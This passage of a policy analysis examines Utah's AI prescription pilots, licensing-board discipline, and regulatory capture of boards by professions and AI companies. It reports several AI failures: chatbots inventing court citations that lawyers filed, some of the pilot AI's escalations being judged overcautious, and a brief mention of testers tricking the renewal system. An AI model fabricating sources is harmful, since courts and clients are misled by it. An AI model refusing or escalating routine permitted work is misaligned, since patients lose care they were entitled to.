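Published accounts of the phases differ, partly because the state revised the first. Each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This is a good change, because under the original threshold of 250 patients across all 192 drugs, the AI could have qualified mostly on allergy pills and vitamins and then begun issuing blood thinners by itself.

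The original agreement also lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, when a physician was still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician agreed with the AI in 97 percent of all recommended renewals. Physicians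 considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it right to | 19 |
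| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) cited the 97 percent figure and judged the results very reasonable. The method behind that figure favours the AI, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the score but not lower it, even though the second physician might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. However, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so some of the first physicians' objections may reflect ordinary differences between doctors.

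The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a fall or a new medicine, the reviewer might have had no reason to suspect either. The state has started an independent evaluation, which its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, list among the improvements to the pilot. The office's October 2026 FAQ includes no findings from the evaluation.

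Even 91 percent is lower than the figure the state first gave. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the Department of Commerce had said that the AI's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99 percent of cases. That number appears to come from a study that Doctronic's two founders co-wrote and the company submitted with its application. The study compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits, a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

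Escalating too many renewals is safer than escalating too few, and the office said it was in no hurry to reduce the number. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but this is doubtful. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician, so escalations are likely to use physicians' time that Doctronic has to pay for, while an automatic renewal brings in $4 at almost no cost.

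### What 250 patients can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards would protect ordinary users. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor to moderate.

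This is reassuring about the pilot but less informative about the AI, because a physician had approved every renewal. A dangerous recommendation would have hurt someone only if the physician missed it too. Doctronic also only has to report harms it knows about, and a patient who goes to an emergency room may never tell the company.

The samples are also small. Suppose the AI makes a seriously dangerous recommendation in a fraction *p* of cases, and reviewers would recognise every one. The chance of seeing none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.2 percent. So after 250 cases without a serious error, the state could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2 percent, or one in 84. If there were still none after all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would be about 0.24 percent.

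Sampling in the third phase would add evidence slowly. If the AI made one serious error in every 1,000 renewals, physicians who reviewed 100 of 1,000 renewals each month would see one about every ten months. The pilot can detect a clearly bad AI, but it would need many more cases to show that an AI is safe enough for a whole state.

Whether Doctronic is safe enough also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Oskowitz and his co-founder Matt Pavelle argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk", because 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*). But Pavelle attributes only about 30 percent of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, and he includes unaffordable drugs among those obstacles, so faster renewals would help only some of the people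 in that 30 percent. The argument could still be right, but to find out, the state would have to measure whether Doctronic's patients miss fewer doses than similar patients without it. The office has left most measures of benefit for later phases.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that at each refill a clinician must reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. They said that patients who renew without this assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

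The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. They said that the board's role was advisory and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They saw no reason to stop the pilot, since a physician was still approving every renewal. They also complained that the board had bypassed the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

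The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, because suspending a phase in which a physician approves every renewal would have protected few patients. The board also described how refills should be handled rather than how they usually are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

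However, the board was right that it should have been consulted. It advises the division that signed the agreement, and the division had months to ask for its views. Reviewers chosen by the AI office can improve a proposal, but the board can object to one in its public meetings. The office has since formed a joint working group with the board, and new proposals go to that group before approval. The board still has no veto, so the division can approve a pilot that every board member opposes.

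Other critics have focused on the later phases. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned the AI office in May that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. It cited an article by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and another by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, in *JAMA Health Forum*. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the medical board to press for safeguards to keep physicians overseeing renewals.

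Mello is less hostile in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), where she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but has doubts about liability. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but she told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet had to decide whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Utah also cannot waive federal law, although the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

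### What the state changed

The criticism had some effect. In its memorandum of May 6, the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office should have caught the problem before patients began using the system, but a legislature would have taken much longer to fix it.

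The office also considered whether to require that the AI see a patient's full medical record. It acknowledged that such records matter most in long-term care, which is what Doctronic offers. But by one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. The office instead requires Doctronic to ask patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and to record the reason if they decline both.

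A patient can therefore refuse both and still get a renewal. The office defended this by saying that its drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring blood test results on file for three drugs that affect clotting and for the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. This exception is more convincing than the general rule, because someone on a blood thinner may have developed kidney disease since the last prescription, whereas someone who renews an allergy spray without sharing any records runs little risk.

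The state has since dropped two drugs: flecainide, the drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app diagnoses and treats mild to moderate acne in adults, from $4.99 a month. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

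Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy seems to have learned from Doctronic. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and required it to submit its terms of service for review before launch. The app may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. After a serious adverse event, Nolla must notify the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

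Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The app then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the last stage, physicians check 10 percent of prescriptions each month, along with every escalation and side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

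A numeric pass mark is a clear improvement, but whether a system passes can depend on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's AI would fail a 95 percent test if only the first physician's opinion counted, and pass if either physician's approval were enough. A system could also pass by luck. If physicians agreed with an AI system 91 percent of the time, it would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 95 percent in 100 cases.

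The condition about adverse events is weaker still. Even if none of the 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent. Acne creams also rarely do serious harm, so even a careless system would probably pass. It would be more useful to know whether the app recognises when a rash is not acne, or when a patient has not mentioned that she is pregnant. Few such patients will be among the first 100, but Nolla could test the app on staged cases like these before treating anyone.

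Utah announced three pilots that week, covering acne, prescription renewals, and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three could eventually lead to care without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The AI office has told the medical board that it has about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

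Doctronic's first term ended in October, and the office says that continuing the pilot requires a new decision. The office should publish the independent evaluation before extending the pilot, because the only agreement rates it has released for the pilot come from physicians who work for Doctronic.

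## Investigating and punishing failures

If Doctronic's AI renewed a prescription that put a patient in hospital, Utah could end its agreement with the company but might have no licence to suspend. In most other states, a board could discipline a physician but not the company.

### Four aims of discipline

Boards discipline people to deter carelessness, remove dangerous practitioners, correct those who can improve, and warn the public. How well discipline achieves each aim depends on whether the board acts against the licensed user, the operator or the AI system.

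| Aim | Licensed user | Operator | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Yes, if the user could have prevented the harm | Yes, if the penalty costs more than carelessness saves | No |
| Remove | Yes | Yes, though another company may buy the software | Yes, but every patient loses the service |
| Correct | Yes, one person at a time | Yes | Yes, for every patient at once |
| Inform | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | Only if patients know which version they used |

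Penalties have to deter the operator, because an AI system has nothing to lose. Suppose a better check for drug interactions would cost an operator $2 million a year. If a state fined the operator $10,000 per violation, the maximum under Illinois's law on AI therapy, but caught only one violation in ten, each violation would cost $1,000 on average. The operator would save money by skipping the check unless it expected this to cause more than 2,000 violations a year.

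Software's clearest advantage is in correcting faults. When a board orders a doctor to take a course on prescribing, at best one doctor improves, whereas an operator that fixes a fault in its software fixes it for every patient. The board would still need evidence that the fix worked and caused no new errors, and boards have little practice in judging such evidence.

Public warnings are incomplete even for human professionals. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the board took 230 adverse public actions that year and sent 459 private letters of concern, which patients cannot look up. Warnings about AI would be harder to use. Few patients know which model drafted their treatment plan, and a product can keep its name when the model behind it changes. A useful notice would have to give version numbers and dates, and clinics would have to tell patients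 which version they were using.

### How often boards punish doctors

State medical boards rarely take serious action against physicians. In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Oshel and Steinbrook counted the revocations, suspensions, surrenders and restrictions that boards reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank. They left out probation because boards can seldom enforce its conditions. Boards took 1,196 serious actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. From 2021 to 2023 they averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 physicians. At that rate, a physician has roughly a 3 percent chance of facing one in a 40-year career.

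The rate also depends heavily on the state. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 physicians and Indiana's took 0.17. Pennsylvania's main medical board, with almost 56,000 licensees, reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors in Ohio behave eleven times worse than doctors in Indiana, so they attribute the gap to the boards. They are probably right about most of it, although state laws differ and a figure of zero may partly reflect missing reports. An earlier study, described in Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, also found wide variation.

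Nobody knows what the right rate of discipline would be. But a company whose agent worked in both Ohio and Indiana could expect very different treatment for the same mistake, even if every state gave its licensing board power over AI.

Boards also depend on other people to report problems. The public made nearly two-thirds of the complaints that the Medical Board of California received in 2024–25. In North Carolina, patients and the public prompted 2,383 of the 3,938 cases that the board opened in 2025, while its own field investigators prompted 381. Patients are much more likely to report a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee than an agent that keeps their insulin slightly too low for three months, because they may just feel tired and may not know that software set the dose. Sherman, the FSMB lawyer, asks boards whether their staff would recognise a complaint about AI.

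Cases also take a long time. In California, complaints spent an average of 155 days in the first stage. Cases that went to sworn investigators stayed there for 542 days, the Attorney General took another 94 to file charges, and 400 more passed before the case ended. These stages add up to more than three years, though the total is only a rough guide because each figure covers a different set of cases. By then an operator may have replaced the model several times, and the board would be ruling on a system no longer in use.

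### Invented citations

The clearest record of discipline for AI failures comes from law, where an opponent and a judge both have reason to look up the cases a lawyer cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. He normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and he does not try to count the fakes that no court noticed.

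The database held 2,334 cases from around the world on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the October version. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The database marks 116 of the lawyers' entries, about one in five, as having led to a professional sanction. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

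Early punishments did not stop the problem. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. The case became famous, but the number of American entries involving lawyers still rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The fines may have prevented some cases, since far more lawyers were using AI by then.

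The worldwide quarterly count has since begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models. If he is right, AI companies have done more to reduce invented citations than the judges who punished lawyers for them.

The remaining errors may be harder to spot. In a 2026 Law Times article about a lawyer who had to pay Ontario's law society $31,150 in costs, Tom Macintosh Zheng, a Toronto lawyer who tracks Canadian cases, says he expects the problem to get worse. Newer models produce more realistic fake citations and also cite real cases that are irrelevant to the argument. Canada had 87 decisions involving such citations in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026.

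The judge in the case imposes most penalties. Regulators discipline lawyers less often, but their discipline can affect a lawyer's whole practice. In July 2026 an Ontario tribunal suspended the Toronto lawyer Mary Hyun-Sook Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the province's law society $10,000 (Mach 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*). Lee had filed a written argument in an estate case that cited only non-existent or irrelevant cases, then told the court that she had not used ChatGPT. The tribunal had not yet published its reasons, and Zheng warned against concluding that misusing AI leads to a six-month suspension, since the lie may have mattered more.

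In April 2026, California's State Bar Court suspended the lawyer Sepideh Ardestani for 30 days, as part of a one-year suspension that was otherwise stayed, with probation for the full year. The case concerned a single motion in a wage dispute, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. Some of the cases cited in the motion did not exist, and others lacked the quoted words or did not support the argument. Ardestani called the errors "typographical" and denied that AI had caused them. A federal judge had already imposed a $1,500 fine. The bar court counted Ardestani's lack of candour as an aggravating factor, and 14 years without discipline and caring for a sick father as mitigating ones.

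In both cases the regulator acted after a judge had found the false citations, and the lawyer's answers to the judge were part of the misconduct. This made the investigation easier because the false statements were already on file. The same approach would work less well against an honest physician whose agent chose a wrong dose, because she would have told no lies and no judge or opponent would have checked the agent's work before the regulator did.

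### Twenty patients or ten thousand

Suppose a doctor treats 2,000 patients a year and harms 1 percent of them, while an AI system treats 5 million and harms 0.2 percent. These figures are invented, as is the table's assumption that one in twenty harmed patients complains.

| | One doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a year | 2,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share harmed | 1% | 0.2% |
| Patients harmed | 20 | 10,000 |
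| Complaints | 1 | 500 |
| Complaints per 100,000 patients | 50 | 10 |

The AI system is five times safer for each patient than the doctor, but it harms 500 times as many people and receives 500 times as many complaints. If a board opened an investigation after three complaints about the same provider, it would open one into the doctor after about three years and one into the AI system after about two days. A newspaper could also publish accurate stories about the system's victims for a year.

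The board should therefore compare rates, which requires knowing how many patients each system treats. Complainants cannot supply that number, so the state would have to require operators to report it.

But an average rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose 1 percent of the system's patients are pregnant and it harms one in ten of them. It would harm 5,000 of the 50,000 pregnant patients, which is half of all the patients it harms, while its overall rate would still be 0.2 percent. If the doctor's 1 percent rate also applies to pregnant patients, the system would be ten times as likely as the doctor to harm them. So the board would also need rates for different kinds of patient and for each version of the software.

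Suspension works poorly at this scale. When a board suspends the doctor, 2,000 people have to find another one. If it suspended the AI system and all its patients went to doctors who harm 1 percent of their patients, injuries would rise from 10,000 a year to 50,000. Each month of suspension would therefore harm about 3,300 more people, even if there were enough doctors to see everyone. If the board instead barred the system from treating pregnant patients, and doctors harmed 1 percent of them, it would prevent about 4,500 of the 10,000 injuries without changing anyone else's care.

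The threat of suspension would hardly deter a company whose system treats millions of people, because the company can reasonably expect that no state will switch it off. A licensing board would need penalties it could actually use, such as a ban on taking new patients, an order to return to an earlier version, or a fine for each person harmed.

A licensing board would have to judge the company's conduct separately from the system's record. A surgeon who operates drunk cannot defend himself by showing that his results are better than his colleagues'. Similarly, if a company knew that its system was harming pregnant patients and did nothing, the board should punish it, even if the system is safer than a doctor on average. If nobody could have known, the board should require the company to fix the fault and leave compensation to the courts.

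### What an investigator would need

To tell negligence from bad luck, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened. For the diabetic patient with a stomach bug, whose agent raised her insulin while she was not eating, the investigator would need the following records:

1. The version of the model and the instructions it was running on that night.
2. The information the agent had, including the date of each blood sugar reading.
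3. Every action it took, with times, and any rule that allowed or should have blocked the action.
4. The limits on the agent, who set them, and any later changes.
5. The alerts it sent, who received them, and when someone opened them.
6. The operator's test results for that version, and its reports of similar cases elsewhere.

With these records, an investigator could distinguish failures that look the same to the patient. If the agent relied on a three-day-old reading because the clinic had turned off the requirement for a new one, the clinic is mainly at fault. If the agent sent an alert that the physician left unopened all day, the board has a case against the physician, unless her employer had given her far too many alerts to read. If the agent exceeded its dosing limit, or the operator had seen the same overdose at four other clinics, the operator is mainly at fault.

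The sixth item matters most for an AI agent, but it is the hardest to get because it concerns other clinics' patients and only the operator has it. Sherman's list of safeguards for boards to consider covers some of the other items. It includes a named person accountable for each output, and a record of what the tool produced and what the person changed.

Records of which AI tool was used often do not exist. According to Vaquill, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database do not identify a specific tool. A judge can punish a fake citation without knowing which program wrote it, but an investigator who cannot identify the program that set a dose has almost no evidence to work from.

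Operators could also delete records too soon. The Cicero Institute's model act would require companies to keep each version of their software for two years. In California, the complaint stage and a sworn investigation together average 697 days, or about 23 months. If a patient waited two months to complain, the version that harmed her could be gone before the investigation ended, unless the board had ordered the company to keep it. A state could prevent this by requiring operators to keep records until patients can no longer complain or sue and any open case has ended.

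Medical boards could use their existing powers to ensure that some agent logs are kept. Problems with medical records contributed to 36 adverse actions in North Carolina in 2025, up from two the year before. If a state declared an agent's log to be part of the patient's medical record, the board could discipline a physician who failed to keep it. Physicians would then have a strong reason to choose operators who supply logs.

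Someone at the board would still have to understand the log. Board staff know how to read a patient's chart, but few have had to work out why a model update changed a dose. Sherman reviewed public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards and found that 24 had put AI on their agendas since 2023. Most of the 24 were only learning about the subject, though New Mexico's board has a standing subcommittee on AI and North Dakota's has bought an AI-assisted tool for its investigations. An agenda item does not show that a board can investigate an agent, and the other 39 boards may not have discussed AI at all.

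Better logs would not be enough if boards still looked at them only after a complaint. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to monitor agents or intervene in what they do. Their paper is mainly about the European Union's AI Act, but a board that meets every two months and waits for complaints is a clear example of the problem.

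### Discipline and lawsuits

Discipline is only one consequence of a failure. An injured person can also sue the professional for malpractice or a product's maker for a defect, and these lawsuits have different aims from discipline.

| | Board discipline | Malpractice suit | Product liability suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The board, usually after a complaint | The injured patient or client | The injured person |
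| Against whom | A licence holder | The professional and often the employer | The maker or seller |
| What they must show | A breach of professional rules, even if nobody was hurt | Careless work that caused harm | A defect that caused harm |
| Result | Limits on the licence, or its loss | Money | Money |

The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended the lawyer Arleesha Wilson on November 24, 2026, over several clients' cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In one, she cited four cases that did not exist. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and he later fined her $7,500. In a separate matter, a couple whose roofing dispute she had handled won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. By her disciplinary hearing in March, she had paid none of the court-ordered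 money. The suspension stops her from taking new clients but does not compensate the couple.

Lawsuits work better than suspension for large AI systems, because damages rise with the number of people harmed and the service can keep running. If each of the 10,000 injured patients in the thought experiment received $50,000, the operator would owe $500 million, or $100 for each patient it treated. It could add that to its prices, and making the system safer would save it money. But few injured patients sue, and many would struggle to prove that a defect caused their harm. Courts also have not settled whether AI software counts as a product.

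Nonalgorithmic describes the AMA's October 2026 liability brief, which assigns responsibility according to the ability to prevent harm. In the insulin case, the operator would be liable for ignoring the same overdose at four other clinics, and the clinic for turning off the requirement for a new reading. The physician would be liable only for her own choices, such as the limits she set, and not for a system she did not control. Physicians benefit from this rule, but it also makes whoever could have prevented the harm most easily liable for it.

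A court could apply the AMA's approach to all three parties. If the operator was mainly at fault, most state medical boards could only close the physician's case and pass on their findings.

A licensing board might not hear about a lawsuit against an AI agent's operator. Insurers must report malpractice payments to the National Practitioner Data Bank when they pay on behalf of an individual practitioner, and boards can search those reports. This rule apparently would not require anyone to report an AI company's settlement of a claim about its own agent. States could close the gap by requiring operators to report such settlements, and the software version involved, to the relevant board.

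## Regulatory capture by professions and by AI companies

A board with the power to suspend an AI agent could use that power to keep out a competitor. Practising physicians hold most of the seats on medical boards, and AI agents may take over some of their work. AI companies have a clear interest in weak rules, and an investor in one of them funds the institute that wrote the best-known bill on clinical AI.

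### Capture, expertise and honest disagreement

Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and toward the interests of an industry or profession. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof that few accusations of capture come close to meeting. A critic has to say what the public interest required, show that the regulator departed from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it.

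Rules based on expertise can look like capture because the professionals who understand the risks may also gain from the rules. Suppose a medical board forbids AI agents from renewing prescriptions for blood thinners without a recent kidney test. The rule keeps some work for physicians, but a pharmacology professor who sees no patients would probably want it too. If the board also forbade agents from renewing prescriptions for allergy sprays, she would see little reason for it. So it helps to ask whether someone with the same knowledge but nothing to gain would make the same rule.

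People with no stake can also disagree. Some may worry most about patients who run out of pills because no clinic has an appointment, and others about patients whose side effects nobody notices. Physicians treat the second group and seldom meet the first, which may affect their judgement even if they never think about income. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this kind of influence cultural capture. Conflict-of-interest rules do little about it because nobody has a conflict to declare.

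### What licensing costs and what it buys

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the pressure to license an occupation usually comes from its own members rather than their customers. He thought they mainly wanted to limit competition, and he would have abolished even the medical licence. George Stigler extended the argument to regulation in general in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries normally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

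Stigler's explanation depends on who has enough at stake to lobby. Suppose a rule adds $20 a year to the dental bills of each of a state's 5 million residents, and the state has 5,000 dentists. The dentists would collect an extra $100 million a year, or an average of $20,000 each, so they have much more reason to lobby over the rule than residents do.

Researchers later tested whether licensing raises wages and restricts entry to occupations. In a national survey, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) found that 29 percent of American workers needed a government licence and that licensing was associated with about 18 percent higher wages. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared workers on either side of state borders and estimated that licensing cuts the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. But Beth Redbird (2017), using three decades of data, found no significant wage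 gain, and thought that formal requirements had opened some occupations to people whom informal hiring had kept out.

A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits and found that those from states with stricter dental licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

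The best evidence that licensing has benefits comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, some American states and cities began to require midwives to hold licences. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that the requirement reduced deaths of mothers by roughly 7 percent. Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) found that the value customers place on licensing offsets about 80 percent of the higher prices they pay, but still estimated a net loss of 12 percent of the total gain that workers and customers get from an occupation.

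Most of these studies compare states that license an occupation with states that do not, so they reveal little about physicians and lawyers, whom every state licenses. The midwives are probably the closest parallel to AI agents. Some were skilled and others dangerous, and women in labour could not easily tell which were which. Patients choosing between medical agents today are in a similar position, so a basic test that removes the worst products could do a lot of good. The case for adding strict rules is much weaker.

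### The dentists of North Carolina

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists. In the 1990s dentists began whitening teeth for a fee, and from about 2003 kiosks and salons offered the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. It also wrote to shopping malls about their kiosks, and the kiosks closed.

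The Federal Trade Commission decided that North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, had unlawfully suppressed competition. The board argued that it was a state agency and so exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). It held that a board controlled by people who practise the occupation it regulates is immune only if it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not practise the occupation.

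Justice Alito correctly pointed out in dissent that regulators can be captured without practising the trade, and that the Court had not said how many practitioners on a board amount to control. The ruling also reaches only boards that restrict competition. Antitrust law offers no remedy if AI companies' influence makes a board too lenient toward them.

If a medical board sends an AI agent's operator a letter ordering it to stop, and no disinterested official has reviewed the order, the operator can sue the board under antitrust law. The operator would still have to prove that the order restrained competition unreasonably, so a board with good evidence of danger could win. Pennsylvania took a safer course against Character.AI by asking a court to decide. Utah's medical board faces little antitrust risk because it only advises officials, who can reject its advice, as they did over Doctronic.

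Two companies soon used the ruling. The telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a Texas Medical Board rule requiring an in-person examination before a physician could prescribe to a new patient. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015, and the legislature replaced it in 2017. LegalZoom sued the North Carolina State Bar in 2015 and settled within months. The next year, North Carolina's legislature allowed software that prepares legal documents, on conditions that included having a lawyer review the templates. An AI company could follow either example, though lawyers' rules are harder to challenge when a state's supreme court has adopted them itself, because courts treat a state supreme court's rules as acts of the state.

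### Who sits on boards, and who complains

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, examined all 1,790 American licensing boards for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). She found that the law requires about 85 percent of them, like North Carolina's dental board, to have a majority of members from the licensed profession. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025) she also attended board meetings, largely in Tennessee. She concluded that boards are strict with unlicensed outsiders but lenient toward licensed members of the profession, including some dangerous doctors.

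Observations from one state may not hold everywhere. If they do, a board might be lenient with a physician who misuses an AI agent but pursue the company that sells the same agent to patients. Researchers could check this in a few years by comparing penalties for similar mistakes.

Complaints about unauthorized practice of law also tend to come from competitors. A draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers says, citing research by Deborah Rhode and Lucy Ricca, among others, that lawyers report nonlawyers more often than consumers do. In a survey published in 1981, Rhode found that only about 2 percent of the matters enforcers handled came from customers and involved a specific injury.

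These figures do not prove that the complaints were baseless. A client who loses her home because of bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad, while the lawyer who takes over her case will see it immediately. But a competitor has a reason to complain even when nobody is hurt. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", and a judge dismissed the case because the firm could not show an injury it could sue over. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay over untested claims it had made to customers, rather than over lawyers' lost fees.

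*Scaling Justice* (Markovich, 2025) argues that regulators should have to show with data that a legal AI tool causes harm before they restrict it. Markovich runs the Justice Technology Association, whose members sell such tools, so she has as clear an interest in the rule as any lawyer. Her proposal is reasonable for a tool that explains a form, since a mistake can usually be corrected, but it is a poor rule for an agent that accepts settlements, because the first evidence of harm would come from people who had already signed away their claims. The companies selling the tools would also hold most of the data.

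Markovich quotes a better objection from the lawyer Damien Riehl, who asks why regulators would pursue small legal companies while leaving alone the large AI companies whose models answer the same questions. A board that acted only against the small companies would protect lawyers from weak competitors but do very little to protect clients.

### Who may own a law firm

Rule 5.4 of the ABA's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, bars lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyers or practising in firms that nonlawyers own. An AI company therefore ordinarily cannot hire lawyers to review its agent's work and sell the work and the review together to the public.

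Defenders of the rule against outside ownership say it protects lawyers' independence. The ABA's delegates reaffirmed this view in 2022, calling such ownership inconsistent with the profession's core values. The danger to independence is real with AI, because an owner that wanted quick growth could tell its lawyers to approve fifty AI-drafted letters an hour. Critics answer that lawyers wrote the rule to suppress competition. Lucian Pera, an ethics lawyer who spoke to the Utah working group, mentioned recent scholarship on the rule's protectionist origins and on the automobile clubs that once provided legal services to their members.

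States that relaxed the rule provide some evidence. The draft report says clients of the moderately innovative companies in Utah's legal sandbox made very few complaints relative to the number of services they received. The working group warned against reading much into this because the data were limited and traditional firms have no comparable complaint line.

When AI does legal work, the ban on nonlawyers owning law firms may make clients less safe. Companies that cannot employ lawyers to review an agent's work tend to sell it with a notice that it is not legal advice, so no lawyer is responsible for it. SixFifty, a legal technology company, manages its legal risk this way. Arizona has a narrower rule, under which nonlawyers may own a firm if a designated lawyer is responsible for its compliance. The Cicero Institute's act takes a similar approach to the ban on companies practising medicine.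 An earlier version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, lets a licensed AI company bill for care but gives it no power over a human clinician's judgement.

### Investors and the bills on clinical AI

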